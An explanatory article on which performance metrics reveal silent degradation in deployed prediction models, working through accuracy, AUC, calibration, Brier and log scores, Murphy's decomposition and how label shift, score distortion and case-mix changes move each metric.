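# Which performance metrics reveal silent degradation in deployed AI systems

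## What silent degradation is and how predictions can go wrong

Silent degradation is a loss of quality in a deployed AI system that causes no error message and does not show in the metrics its operators watch. A deployed system is one in working use, such as a hospital model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a bank model that scores card payments for fraud, or a chatbot that answers customers. Developers test such a system before release, and people usually trust it because of the results, but those results only measure how well it performs on the test data. After release, the patients, fraudsters and data feeds change, and the system can get worse at its job even though nothing has broken.

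Outages are easier to catch than silent degradation because requests time out, error counts climb, and an engineer is alerted. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out that a machine learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions deteriorate. Response times and error rates, the standard measures in software monitoring, then look normal. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether a system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it continues to work as intended (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*). A fraud model that scores every payment within a few milliseconds passes an operational check even if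 its scores are inaccurate.

Silent failures are often slow. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) contrasts the "soft failure" of a gradual decline, which may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring, with the "hard failure" that a single unreadable image or extreme lab value can trigger. But sudden faults can also go unnoticed. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and industry. One participant described a data filter that wrongly excluded a quarter of the team's data. The fault was present as soon as the filter was introduced, but the team took a few months to notice it.

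People are often the first to notice degradation. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," another participant told Leest and colleagues. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts from a widely used sepsis model, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Such complaints are hard to interpret. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the extra alerts could have come from a model that no longer suited its patients, but that even accurate alerts disrupt a short-staffed ward.

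Whether degradation is silent depends on which metrics a team monitors. A decline that doesn't show up on one dashboard can be obvious on another that measures something different.

### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

Take a model that predicts whether some event will happen, such as a default on a loan. It gives each case a score between 0 and 1, meant as a probability. The share of all cases in which the event happens is the base rate. Suppose that at launch the model scores 1,000 cases and only ever produces two scores:

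| Score | Cases | Events | Non-events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The simplest measure of quality is accuracy, the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. It requires a threshold score for predicting an event. At 0.5, the model predicts an event for the 200 cases that score 0.6 and none for the other 800. It classifies 120 of the 200 and 720 of the 800 correctly, for an accuracy of 84%. That is only four percentage points better than a rule that predicts "no event" for every case, which is right 80% of the time because the base rate is 20%. At a base rate of 2%, the same rule would be 98% accurate.

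Discrimination is how well the scores separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of events caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random case with the event scores higher than a random case without it. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019) gives a way to calculate it by hand. Every event is paired with every non-event, and the AUC is the number of pairs in which the event has the higher score, plus half the number of ties, all divided by the total number of pairs.

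In the example there are 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs.

- The event scores higher when it sits at 0.6 and the non-event at 0.1: 120 × 720 = 86,400 pairs.
- The scores tie when both sit at 0.6 (120 × 80 = 9,600) or both at 0.1 (80 × 720 = 57,600): 67,200 pairs.
- The event scores lower in the remaining 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs, which earn nothing.

The AUC is therefore (86,400 + 33,600) / 160,000 = 0.75. A perfect ranking would give 1, and scores unrelated to the outcome would give 0.5.

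Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The event should occur in about 10% of the cases given a 10% probability and in about 60% of those given 60%. The model in the table meets this standard exactly.

Two small changes to the example show that these qualities are separate. The first change is to halve every score, so that 0.1 becomes 0.05 and 0.6 becomes 0.3. Every case keeps its place in the ranking, so the AUC is still 0.75. Gneiting and Walz list it as a basic property of the AUC that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can change it. But the probabilities are now badly wrong, because they add up to 100 expected events and 200 happen. With the threshold still at 0.5, the model flags nobody and misses all 200 events, yet its accuracy falls only from 84% to 80%. If the threshold had been 0.25, halving the scores would have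 changed no decisions, and accuracy would have stayed at 84%, so neither metric would have changed. Anyone who used the scores as probabilities, for instance to set loan prices or reserves, would still be working from numbers half the size they should be.

Now go back to the launch model and replace every score with the base rate, 0.2. Calibration is perfect, since 20% of the cases given 20% have the event. But every pair is a tie, the AUC is 0.5, and the scores are no help in deciding which loan to refuse. A weather service that announced the yearly average chance of rain each morning would be calibrated in the same way. (Some measures, the proper scoring rules, respond to both kinds of fault, because their expected value is best when a forecaster states its true belief.)

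Calibration matters when someone uses a predicted probability to make a decision. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for choosing more advanced surgery is 10%, which means surgeons accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. That reasoning holds only if about 10% of the tumours given a 10% probability are malignant. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but it would put even women at extremely high risk below the threshold for the surgery they need.

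Real models can differ in this way too. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of two million patients in the United Kingdom. The two discriminated almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, almost twice the 110 selected by the well-calibrated QRISK2. A health service that compared only AUCs would have picked Framingham, with no warning that it would select so many more men for treatment.

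### Three ways the data can change

A model that is well calibrated at launch may not stay that way. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because populations, measurements and medical practice change (*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, 2023). Temporal shift is any change over time in the data a deployed system receives. Researchers classify it by what changes and what stays the same. X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and P for probability.

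**Label shift** is a change in the base rate, P(Y), while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(X given Y), stay the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of seasonal flu. More people have flu in winter, but those who have it cough and run a fever much as they would in summer.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), while the chance of the outcome for a given input, P(Y given X), stays the same. Guan and colleagues describe a diagnostic model trained on elderly patients and then used in a clinic on younger ones. Patients with the same symptoms and test results are still equally likely to have the disease, but the clinic sees a different mix of symptoms and results.

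**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y given X). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses fashion as an example. A model that predicts from a photograph whether shoppers will find a coat stylish becomes outdated as tastes change, even if the photograph shows the same coat.

The three are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Label shift also changes the probability of the outcome for a given input, since the same cough is more likely to be flu in January than in July. However, the new base rate accounts for all of that change. Concept drift changes what the inputs mean, so updating the base rate would not correct the predictions.

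Different kinds of shift also commonly occur together, and sometimes the model causes them. The same textbook chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose data link Oxford shoes to repayment and sneakers to default. Once the lender starts approving loans on that basis, applicants notice and all start wearing Oxfords. This changes both the mix of inputs and the chance that a person in Oxfords will repay.

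Shifts can also begin inside the organisation. In six of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues ran, faults in the organisation's own data came up as the main type of failure. One team found that a feature from an upstream system had been arriving empty. A broken data feed and a real change in the customers can produce similar changes in the model's inputs.

The distinction matters for monitoring because each kind of shift affects discrimination and calibration differently. Van Calster and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to changes of place and time.

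### Outcomes that come late or never

Accuracy, AUC and calibration all compare a model's scores with actual outcomes, which are already in the data during development but have yet to occur in live use. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the interval between a decision and its outcome the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, until customers report charges they did not make, and months to years for insurance claims, while clinical outcomes can also take years. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a companion study on consumer loans, gives a wait of 12 to 36 months for credit defaults and 30 to 180 days for fraud. The lag is a nuisance even in faster businesses, and an engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) complained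 that feedback was "always delayed by at least 2 weeks".

Some outcomes are never observed because the system's decisions prevent them. A lender does not find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If a hospital acts on a high risk score and the treatment works, the patient stays well and the prediction looks like a false alarm. Some of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed avoided this problem with a holdout group, a small share of cases that the model scores but nobody acts on. Others could not, because regulation or the risk of losses ruled out withholding the intervention.

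Monitoring the inputs, which are available at once, can detect some shifts but not all of them. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which a classifier sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and the two words swap meanings overnight. Every answer is now wrong, but the pictures are the same as before, so no test on the pictures alone could detect the change. Solozobov found the same problem in a simulation on about 590,000 card transactions, where monitors that needed no outcomes caught covariate shift in every time window but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Input monitors can also raise unnecessary alarms, because many input shifts don't harm the predictions, and people soon ignore alarms that go off for every shift.

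So there are few chances to check a live model against real outcomes, and each may come after a long wait. A lender who waits two years for defaults and then computes only the AUC would not detect that the model's scores had halved in the meantime. Many organisations have no monitoring plan at all. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Evidence on what works is also thin. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, nine evaluate it in live production.

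The person monitoring such a system first chooses a score to track and works out which metrics each likely shift would change, then measures those metrics on live outcomes as they arrive. Next, they set alarms, including some for months when no outcomes are available. When an alarm proves justified, they decide whether to adjust the model's probabilities, revise the model or train a new one.

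## Choosing a score to track: proper scoring rules and their parts

Monitoring a model requires at least one metric that gets worse whenever the model's probabilities do, whatever the fault. Accuracy, AUC and calibration can each miss a fault. Halving every score in the running example left the AUC at 0.75, and replacing every score with the base rate left calibration perfect. Proper scoring rules respond to both faults. Much of the early work on them came from weather forecasting, where forecasters issue probabilities every day and soon learn the outcomes.

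### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tried to stop forecasters from gaming their evaluations. Brier observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. A good score should give them no advantage for choosing forecasts this way.

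In today's form, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A case given 0.6 costs (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. For the 1,000 launch cases in the running example, the costs add up to 80 × 0.81 + 720 × 0.01 + 120 × 0.16 + 80 × 0.36 = 120, which makes a Brier score of 0.120. (Brier's own formula also counted the probability that the event would not happen. That doubles every value for a yes-or-no event, so scores in some older papers run from 0 to 2.)

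A score is proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better by stating something other than its true belief. It is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q but states p. Its expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. So the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating q, and stating any other p adds (p − q)² to that penalty.

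The squaring is essential. If a team scores forecasts by the absolute difference instead, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 and states p expects a penalty of 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p, which is smallest at p = 1. Tuning a model on that score would push it towards false certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, find a similar fault in the "linear score", which is the probability density the forecast placed on the actual outcome.

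The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A case given 0.6 scores 0.51 if the event happens and 0.92 if it does not. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score for stating p is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This has its only minimum at p = q, so the log score is also strictly proper. The launch model's average log score is 0.395. Gneiting and Raftery flip the signs so that higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower as better. A rising score can therefore mean improvement or degradation, so it is worth checking which convention a monitoring tool follows.

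### What accuracy, AUC and ECE leave out

Accuracy is a proper score only in the weak sense, and only when the threshold is 0.5. Reporting the true probability then gives the highest expected accuracy, but so does reporting any other probability on the same side of 0.5. A model that changed every 0.6 to 0.99 would have the same accuracy. At other thresholds, accuracy isn't even weakly proper. If the threshold is 0.25 and the true probability of an event is 0.3, a model that reports 0.3 predicts the event and is right 30% of the time, while a model that reports 0.2 predicts no event and is right 70% of the time.

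The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving the true probabilities doesn't change it. Because it compares events with non-events, it also doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, calculated over groups of cases with similar stated probabilities and weighted by group size. Like any pure measure of calibration, it does not reflect how well a system tells risky cases from safe ones.

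ECE can even penalise a forecaster for stating the true probabilities. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) describe cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, with no two alike. A forecaster who states each one exactly has a single case in each group. The observed frequency in each group is then either 0 or 1, so it differs from the stated probability by at least one third, and the ECE is also at least one third. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has one large group and an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Putting nearby probabilities into shared bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the common calibration measures, including binned ones, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never raises the measured error.

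A forecaster that makes predictions one after another, as in live use, can also improve its calibration score by giving probabilities it knows are wrong. Suppose it gives 0.5 to each of 100 coin tosses and 54 come up heads. If it then gives 0.5 to eight later events that it knows will not happen, 54 of the 108 events have happened and its calibration is perfect. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no calibration measure can fully remove this kind of incentive in the sequential setting if it meets the basic requirements that its error vanish for calibrated forecasters and not for miscalibrated ones. Foster and Hart (2022) argue that the Brier score is the better test of expertise because a forecaster can always make its calibration score arbitrarily small.

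A truthful calibration measure exists for cases that come as one batch. Hartline and colleagues split the range of scores at a random point, square the total error on each side, and average over all possible splits. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends this measure to models that choose among several classes. According to the paper, applying the yes-or-no version to the model's reported confidence alone is not truthful.

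If developers use expected calibration error (ECE) to tune a sepsis model and choose between versions, they will tend to end up with the version whose predicted risks stay closest to the average sepsis rate, even if they don't intend to.

### A score as an average over decision-makers

The many strictly proper scores differ in how much weight they give to different decision thresholds. Surgeons who use ADNEX often act at a predicted risk of 10%, while other decision-makers use other thresholds.

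The Brier score is twice the average loss in a group of people who all use the same forecast probability p but act at different thresholds, spread evenly from 0 to 1. A person with threshold c acts when p is above c. They lose c if they act and the event does not happen, and 1 − c if they do not act and it does. With these losses, acting and waiting are equally good when the true probability is exactly c, so c is the right threshold for that person. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above p has failed to act, and the average loss across the whole group is (1 − p)²/2. If it does not happen, everyone with a threshold below p has acted unnecessarily, and the average loss across the group is p²/2.

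Gneiting and Raftery present the general result, which comes from the statistician Mark Schervish. Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is an average of this kind, with its own weights on the thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold. The log score uses the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as large at a threshold of 1% as at 50%.

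Halving the scores in the running example raises the Brier score from 0.120 to 0.140. All of the increase comes from people with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.1, who no longer act on the low group, and people with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, who no longer act on the high group. Everyone else makes the same decisions as before.

This is also a limitation, because if everyone who uses a model acts when the predicted probability reaches 10%, most of its Brier score reflects losses from decisions that nobody makes. A team in that position should also track the losses at the 10% threshold directly, though a score for one threshold is again only weakly proper.

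### Murphy's decomposition

A proper score shows a team that something has changed but not what. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that help identify the change. His derivation was long, and Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter one. We can also derive the three parts by reusing the algebra from the proof above.

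Take all the cases that share a stated probability P, and let f be the observed frequency of events among them. Their average cost is

f(1 − P)² + (1 − f)P² = (P − f)² + f(1 − f).

The Brier score is the average of this over all groups, weighted by size. The f(1 − f) part simplifies further. The frequencies f average out to the base rate, b, so the average of f(1 − f) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)². Putting these together gives

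Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability is the average of (P − f)², the squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency;
- resolution is the average of (f − b)², which measures how far the observed frequencies spread out around the base rate;
- uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the base rate.

Despite the name, a high reliability value is bad, and a calibrated model has a reliability of zero. High resolution is good, and a model that gives every case the same score has a resolution of zero. At launch, the model in the running example has a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.16, which gives 0.12 as before.

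Siegert shows that each part can also be computed easily from the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the model's own, a corrected set that replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency, and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is the model's score minus the corrected set's score. Resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the corrected set's score, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

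### When the base rate halves

Suppose the economy improves after launch and loan defaults fall by half, but borrowers who default look the same as before, as do borrowers who repay. This is a pure label shift. The model is unchanged and still assigns a default probability of 0.6 to 60% of borrowers who default and 10% of those who repay.

| | At launch | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
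| Cases scored 0.1 | 800, with 80 events (10%) | 850, with 40 events (4.7%) |
| Cases scored 0.6 | 200, with 120 events (60%) | 150, with 60 events (40%) |
| Mean prediction | 20% | 17.5% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 87% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "no event" | 80% | 90% |
| Brier score | 0.120 | 0.0825 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0400 | 0.0159 |
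| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.0900 |
| Skill against a base-rate forecast | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The model now predicts 175 defaults, but only 100 happen. Borrowers it scores at 0.6 default 40% of the time, so at a threshold of 0.5 it refuses people who will probably repay. It is now less accurate than a rule that approves everyone. Yet a dashboard of AUC, accuracy and the Brier score would suggest a good quarter, because one of the three is steady and the other two have improved.

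The Brier score improved even though the model got worse, because the uncertainty term fell by 0.07. That more than offset the 0.0084 added by miscalibration and the 0.0241 added by the loss of resolution. Uncertainty fell because the event became rarer, and forecasts of rare events have lower error on average.

A model whose predictions are perfect can get a much worse Brier score when outcomes become harder to predict, while a real fault may barely change the score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) compares two changes to a case whose true probability is 0.1. If the model overstates the probability by ten percentage points, the expected Brier score rises by 0.01. If the true probability rises to 0.2 and the model predicts it exactly, the expected score rises by 0.07. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 patients, perfect predictions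 had a median Brier score of 0.168 in one population, while forecasts that were ten points too high scored 0.064 in another population where outcomes were easier to predict. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population and context, which is rarely possible in a live system because the cases change from month to month.

### Skill scores and what to compare with

A skill score reduces the problem by measuring how much better the model does than a simple reference forecast. For the Brier score, it is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the reference's score. A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast as good as the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. If the reference always forecasts the current base rate, skill equals (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty. In the example, skill falls from 0.25 to 0.08, so the model has lost about two thirds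 of its advantage over forecasting the base rate for every borrower.

The base rate still affects skill. Correcting the stated probabilities to 4.7% and 40% would return reliability to zero but raise skill only to 0.18. The rest of the fall in skill comes from events becoming rarer, since the model ranks borrowers exactly as well as before. Rarer events can also lower resolution, so a drop in resolution alone does not prove that a model has become worse at telling cases apart.

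The model's skill also depends on the reference forecast. The lender did not know in advance that defaults would halve, and without a model it might well have kept assuming 20%. A constant forecast of 0.2 scores 0.10 after the shift, and the model's skill against that reference is 0.175. Both skill figures are correct. The current base rate gives the stricter comparison, while the launch base rate shows what the model adds for an organisation that would not otherwise have updated its estimate.

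Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever people would use if the model were unavailable, and that a long-run average is often too weak when outcomes have trends or seasons. In one example, a system that predicts European summer temperatures had an average error of 0.138 degrees, measured with a score that generalises the Brier score to continuous quantities. The error was 0.22 for the historical record and 0.18 for a simple forecast based on the previous summer. The system's skill was therefore 37% against the record but 23% against the simple forecast.

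*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the current step.

Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Murphy showed that, for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so skill is fine for tracking one model over large batches. The plain Brier score is safer for choosing between two models on the same cases. Both models face the same base rate, so the uncertainty term cancels out of the comparison.

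### Models with many different scores

The running example has two scores, but most models produce thousands of different ones, often with only one case at each. The usual solution is to sort them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, but the choice of bins affects the answer. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plots observed frequency against stated probability for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and gets drastically different pictures with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Also, when scores within a bin differ, Murphy's three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

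Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data with isotonic regression. The algorithm sorts the cases by score, then merges neighboring groups wherever the lower-scoring one has the higher event frequency, until the frequency never falls as the score rises. The merged groups are the bins, and their frequencies serve as the corrected forecasts in the three-way comparison of scores. The parts are never negative and always add up. When the observed frequencies already rise with the score, as they do in the running example, the result matches Murphy's.

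The Niamey forecasts, which cover 86 days, show what the parts can reveal:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Historical reference forecast | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

Miscalibration and discrimination here correspond to reliability and resolution. The ensemble, one of the world's leading forecasting systems, scored worse than a constant forecast of that season's rain frequency. It separated wet days from dry ones better than the historical reference did, but its probabilities were miscalibrated, which caused the poor score. With its probabilities recalibrated, it would have scored 0.200, though that figure is somewhat optimistic because the correction uses the same 86 days that it is scored on.

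The decomposition also works for other scores. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proves that any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event splits into a calibration part and a "refinement" part, which corresponds to uncertainty minus resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the three-part version to outcomes with any finite number of categories. It replaces the squared gap with the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for stating one probability when another is true.

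In the running example, the log score is misleading in the same way as the Brier score. It falls from 0.395 to 0.291 after the shift, while its reliability part rises from 0 to 0.028 and its skill drops from 0.21 to 0.11. Raw numbers from different scores are not comparable. For the same solar-flare forecasts, analysed in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers: The Triptych* (2023), the uncertainty is 0.211 under the Brier score and 0.614 under the log score.

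None of these decompositions shows how much resolution a model could have had. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives the example of a population in which half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and the inputs identify which half each case belongs to. A model that predicts 0.5 for every case is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.09 is noise that no model using those inputs could remove, and 0.16 comes from the model not using the information in those inputs. Low resolution can result from either noise or unused information, and distinguishing them requires an estimate of the true probabilities from the inputs, for instance from a stronger model. Few monitoring teams have one running.

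### Which scores to log

The main argument for the log score is that it is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors on rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and the model predicts 0.01%, a hundred times too low. This error raises the expected Brier score by only about 1%, from 0.0099 to 0.0100, but raises the expected log score by about 65%, from 0.056 to 0.092. That sensitivity is valuable for fraud, where the base rate is low and people act on small probabilities.

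The log score's weakness is that its penalty has no upper limit. If a model gives an event a probability of exactly 0 and the event happens, the log score is infinite, and so is the whole month's average. Software usually avoids this by replacing 0 with a tiny number, but the penalty then depends on which number is used. It is 16.1 for one in ten million and 34.5 for one in a quadrillion. Even without zeros, a few cases can dominate the average. One event that the model had put at one in a billion adds about 0.021 to the average over 1,000 cases, while a single case can add at most 0.001 to the Brier score. Such a case may be an important warning or an error in recording the outcome.

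The Brier score is therefore the steadier choice for a main trend line, with the log score tracked alongside it where rare events matter. A team that uses the log score should set the lower limit on probabilities in advance, count how many cases hit it, and individually review the cases with the largest penalties.

For each batch of outcomes, the log should include the number of cases, the base rate, the mean prediction, the three parts of the Brier score, and the skill score with its reference named. The mean prediction and the base rate are the easiest to compute, and in the running example the gap between 17.5% and 10% would have been enough to start an investigation. But a model whose predictions are too high for some cases and too low for others can still have the right mean, so the reliability part is needed to measure those errors. The raw Brier score should always appear next to the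 uncertainty part, since a change in the base rate can move both by more than any fault in the model.

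## Which metric moves under which kind of change

When defaults halved in the running example, the AUC stayed at exactly 0.75 while the model's probabilities became much too high. The same would happen to any model under that kind of shift, because the AUC and calibration depend on different parts of the data. We can use the same reasoning to predict which metric will move under other kinds of change.

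Let S be the model's score. Accuracy, AUC, calibration and the Brier score all depend only on how often each score occurs together with each outcome. That joint distribution can be split in two ways:

P(S, Y) = P(Y) × P(S given Y) = P(S) × P(Y given S).

Because the AUC compares events with non-events, it depends only on P(S given Y). Calibration depends on P(Y given S). A change in the data can alter one of these and leave the other as it was. (The event can be anything, including the correctness of a language model's answer.)

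Because the model gives only two scores, the AUC equals one half plus half the difference between the share of events that score 0.6 and the share of non-events that do. At launch these shares are 60% and 10%, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

### When only the base rate changes

Label shift leaves P(X given Y) unchanged, and the model still gives the same inputs the same scores, so P(S given Y) is also unchanged. The AUC therefore stays the same, as do the share of events caught and the false-alarm rate at any threshold, whether the model is good or bad. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) interprets the AUC of a calibrated model as an average of accuracy over many possible base rates, which gives no special weight to the current one.

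Label shift changes the true probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' theorem, the odds for a given case are the odds at the base rate multiplied by a likelihood ratio, P(X given event) / P(X given no event). Label shift changes the base rate but not the likelihood ratio, so it multiplies the true odds of every case by the same factor and moves every true log-odds by the same constant. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) derives an equivalent formula for any number of classes.

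In the running example, the base-rate odds fell from 1/4 to 1/9. That multiplies every borrower's odds by 4/9, which lowers every log-odds by 0.81. This equal shift in log-odds lowers risk by 20 percentage points for the high group and about five for the low group.

A rising base rate has the opposite effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that estimates the probability that a social media post is unsafe. If the share of unsafe posts rises from 20% to 35% and the model isn't retrained, 59% of posts scored 0.4 are unsafe, as are 35% of posts scored 0.2. Expected calibration error rises from 0.01 to 0.15, while accuracy drops only modestly. A platform that sends only posts above a fixed score to human review would let through more unsafe posts than it intended.

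Accuracy can improve while the probabilities get worse, as in the running example. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes. The networks classified 87.0% of cases correctly when the classes were balanced and 90.1% when one class had shrunk to 10% of the cases. But correcting the outputs for the new base rate would have raised the 90.1% to 94.0%.

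Real credit data show a similar fault. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three types of model on data from a different period and found calibration errors of 0.071 to 0.081. Recalibration cut these to between 0.005 and 0.029, which is consistent with a changed base rate and a mismatched probability scale. The recalibration used outcomes from the test period itself, so it helps diagnose the fault, but a lender could not have applied it at the time.

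### When something distorts the scores

Calibration can also fail when the population stays the same and the scores change, as with the halved scores in the running example. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so Gneiting and Walz say it measures "potential" predictive ability. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021, *Model-Based ROC Curve*) simulated 14 distortions that shifted or stretched a model's predictions, and the AUC was 0.740 every time.

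Medical researchers often select equal numbers of people with and without a disease, even if the disease is rare. A model trained on such a sample predicts log-odds that are too high by a constant as soon as a clinic starts using it, but its AUC is unaffected.

These distortions also affect decisions that use a fixed threshold. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) warns that a model can have a good AUC on two datasets even when its outputs are distributed so differently that the best threshold for one is a poor choice for the other.

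The invariance also limits what recalibration can do. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which studies models that predict students' answers, points out that temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by the same number, leaves the AUC unchanged. Recalibration methods that give several neighbouring scores the same corrected value can change the AUC slightly by creating ties.

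### When the mix of cases changes

Now suppose the lender's advertising attracts safer applicants. Of 1,000 borrowers, 950 score 0.1 and 50 score 0.6. Each group's risk is the same as at launch, so the low group has 95 defaults and the high group has 30.

Calibration is still perfect. The model predicts 125 defaults and 125 happen, with the right frequency at each score. But the high group now contains only 24% of the defaults and 2.3% of the borrowers who repay. As a result, both borrowers have the same score in 75% of the pairs compared, up from 42% at launch, and the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.61.

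The probabilities are as accurate for each borrower as before. The model is less useful for choosing between applicants because they are more alike, but it doesn't need repair. A more varied mix would have the opposite effect. If the two groups were the same size, the AUC would be 0.77.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues found a similar drop with continuous scores. Their model has an AUC of 0.740 and one predictor, which follows a bell curve. Halving the predictor's spread lowers the AUC to 0.641, even though the model remains calibrated.

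People in a real cohort can become more alike over time. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) tested a risk model on the same group of people at successively later dates. The AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.838 for women and from 0.845 to 0.814 for men. Calibration got slightly worse, with the average error for men rising from 0.001 after one year to 0.003 after four. According to the paper, this probably happened because people at high risk had their events early and left the group, so those who remained were healthier and harder to tell apart.

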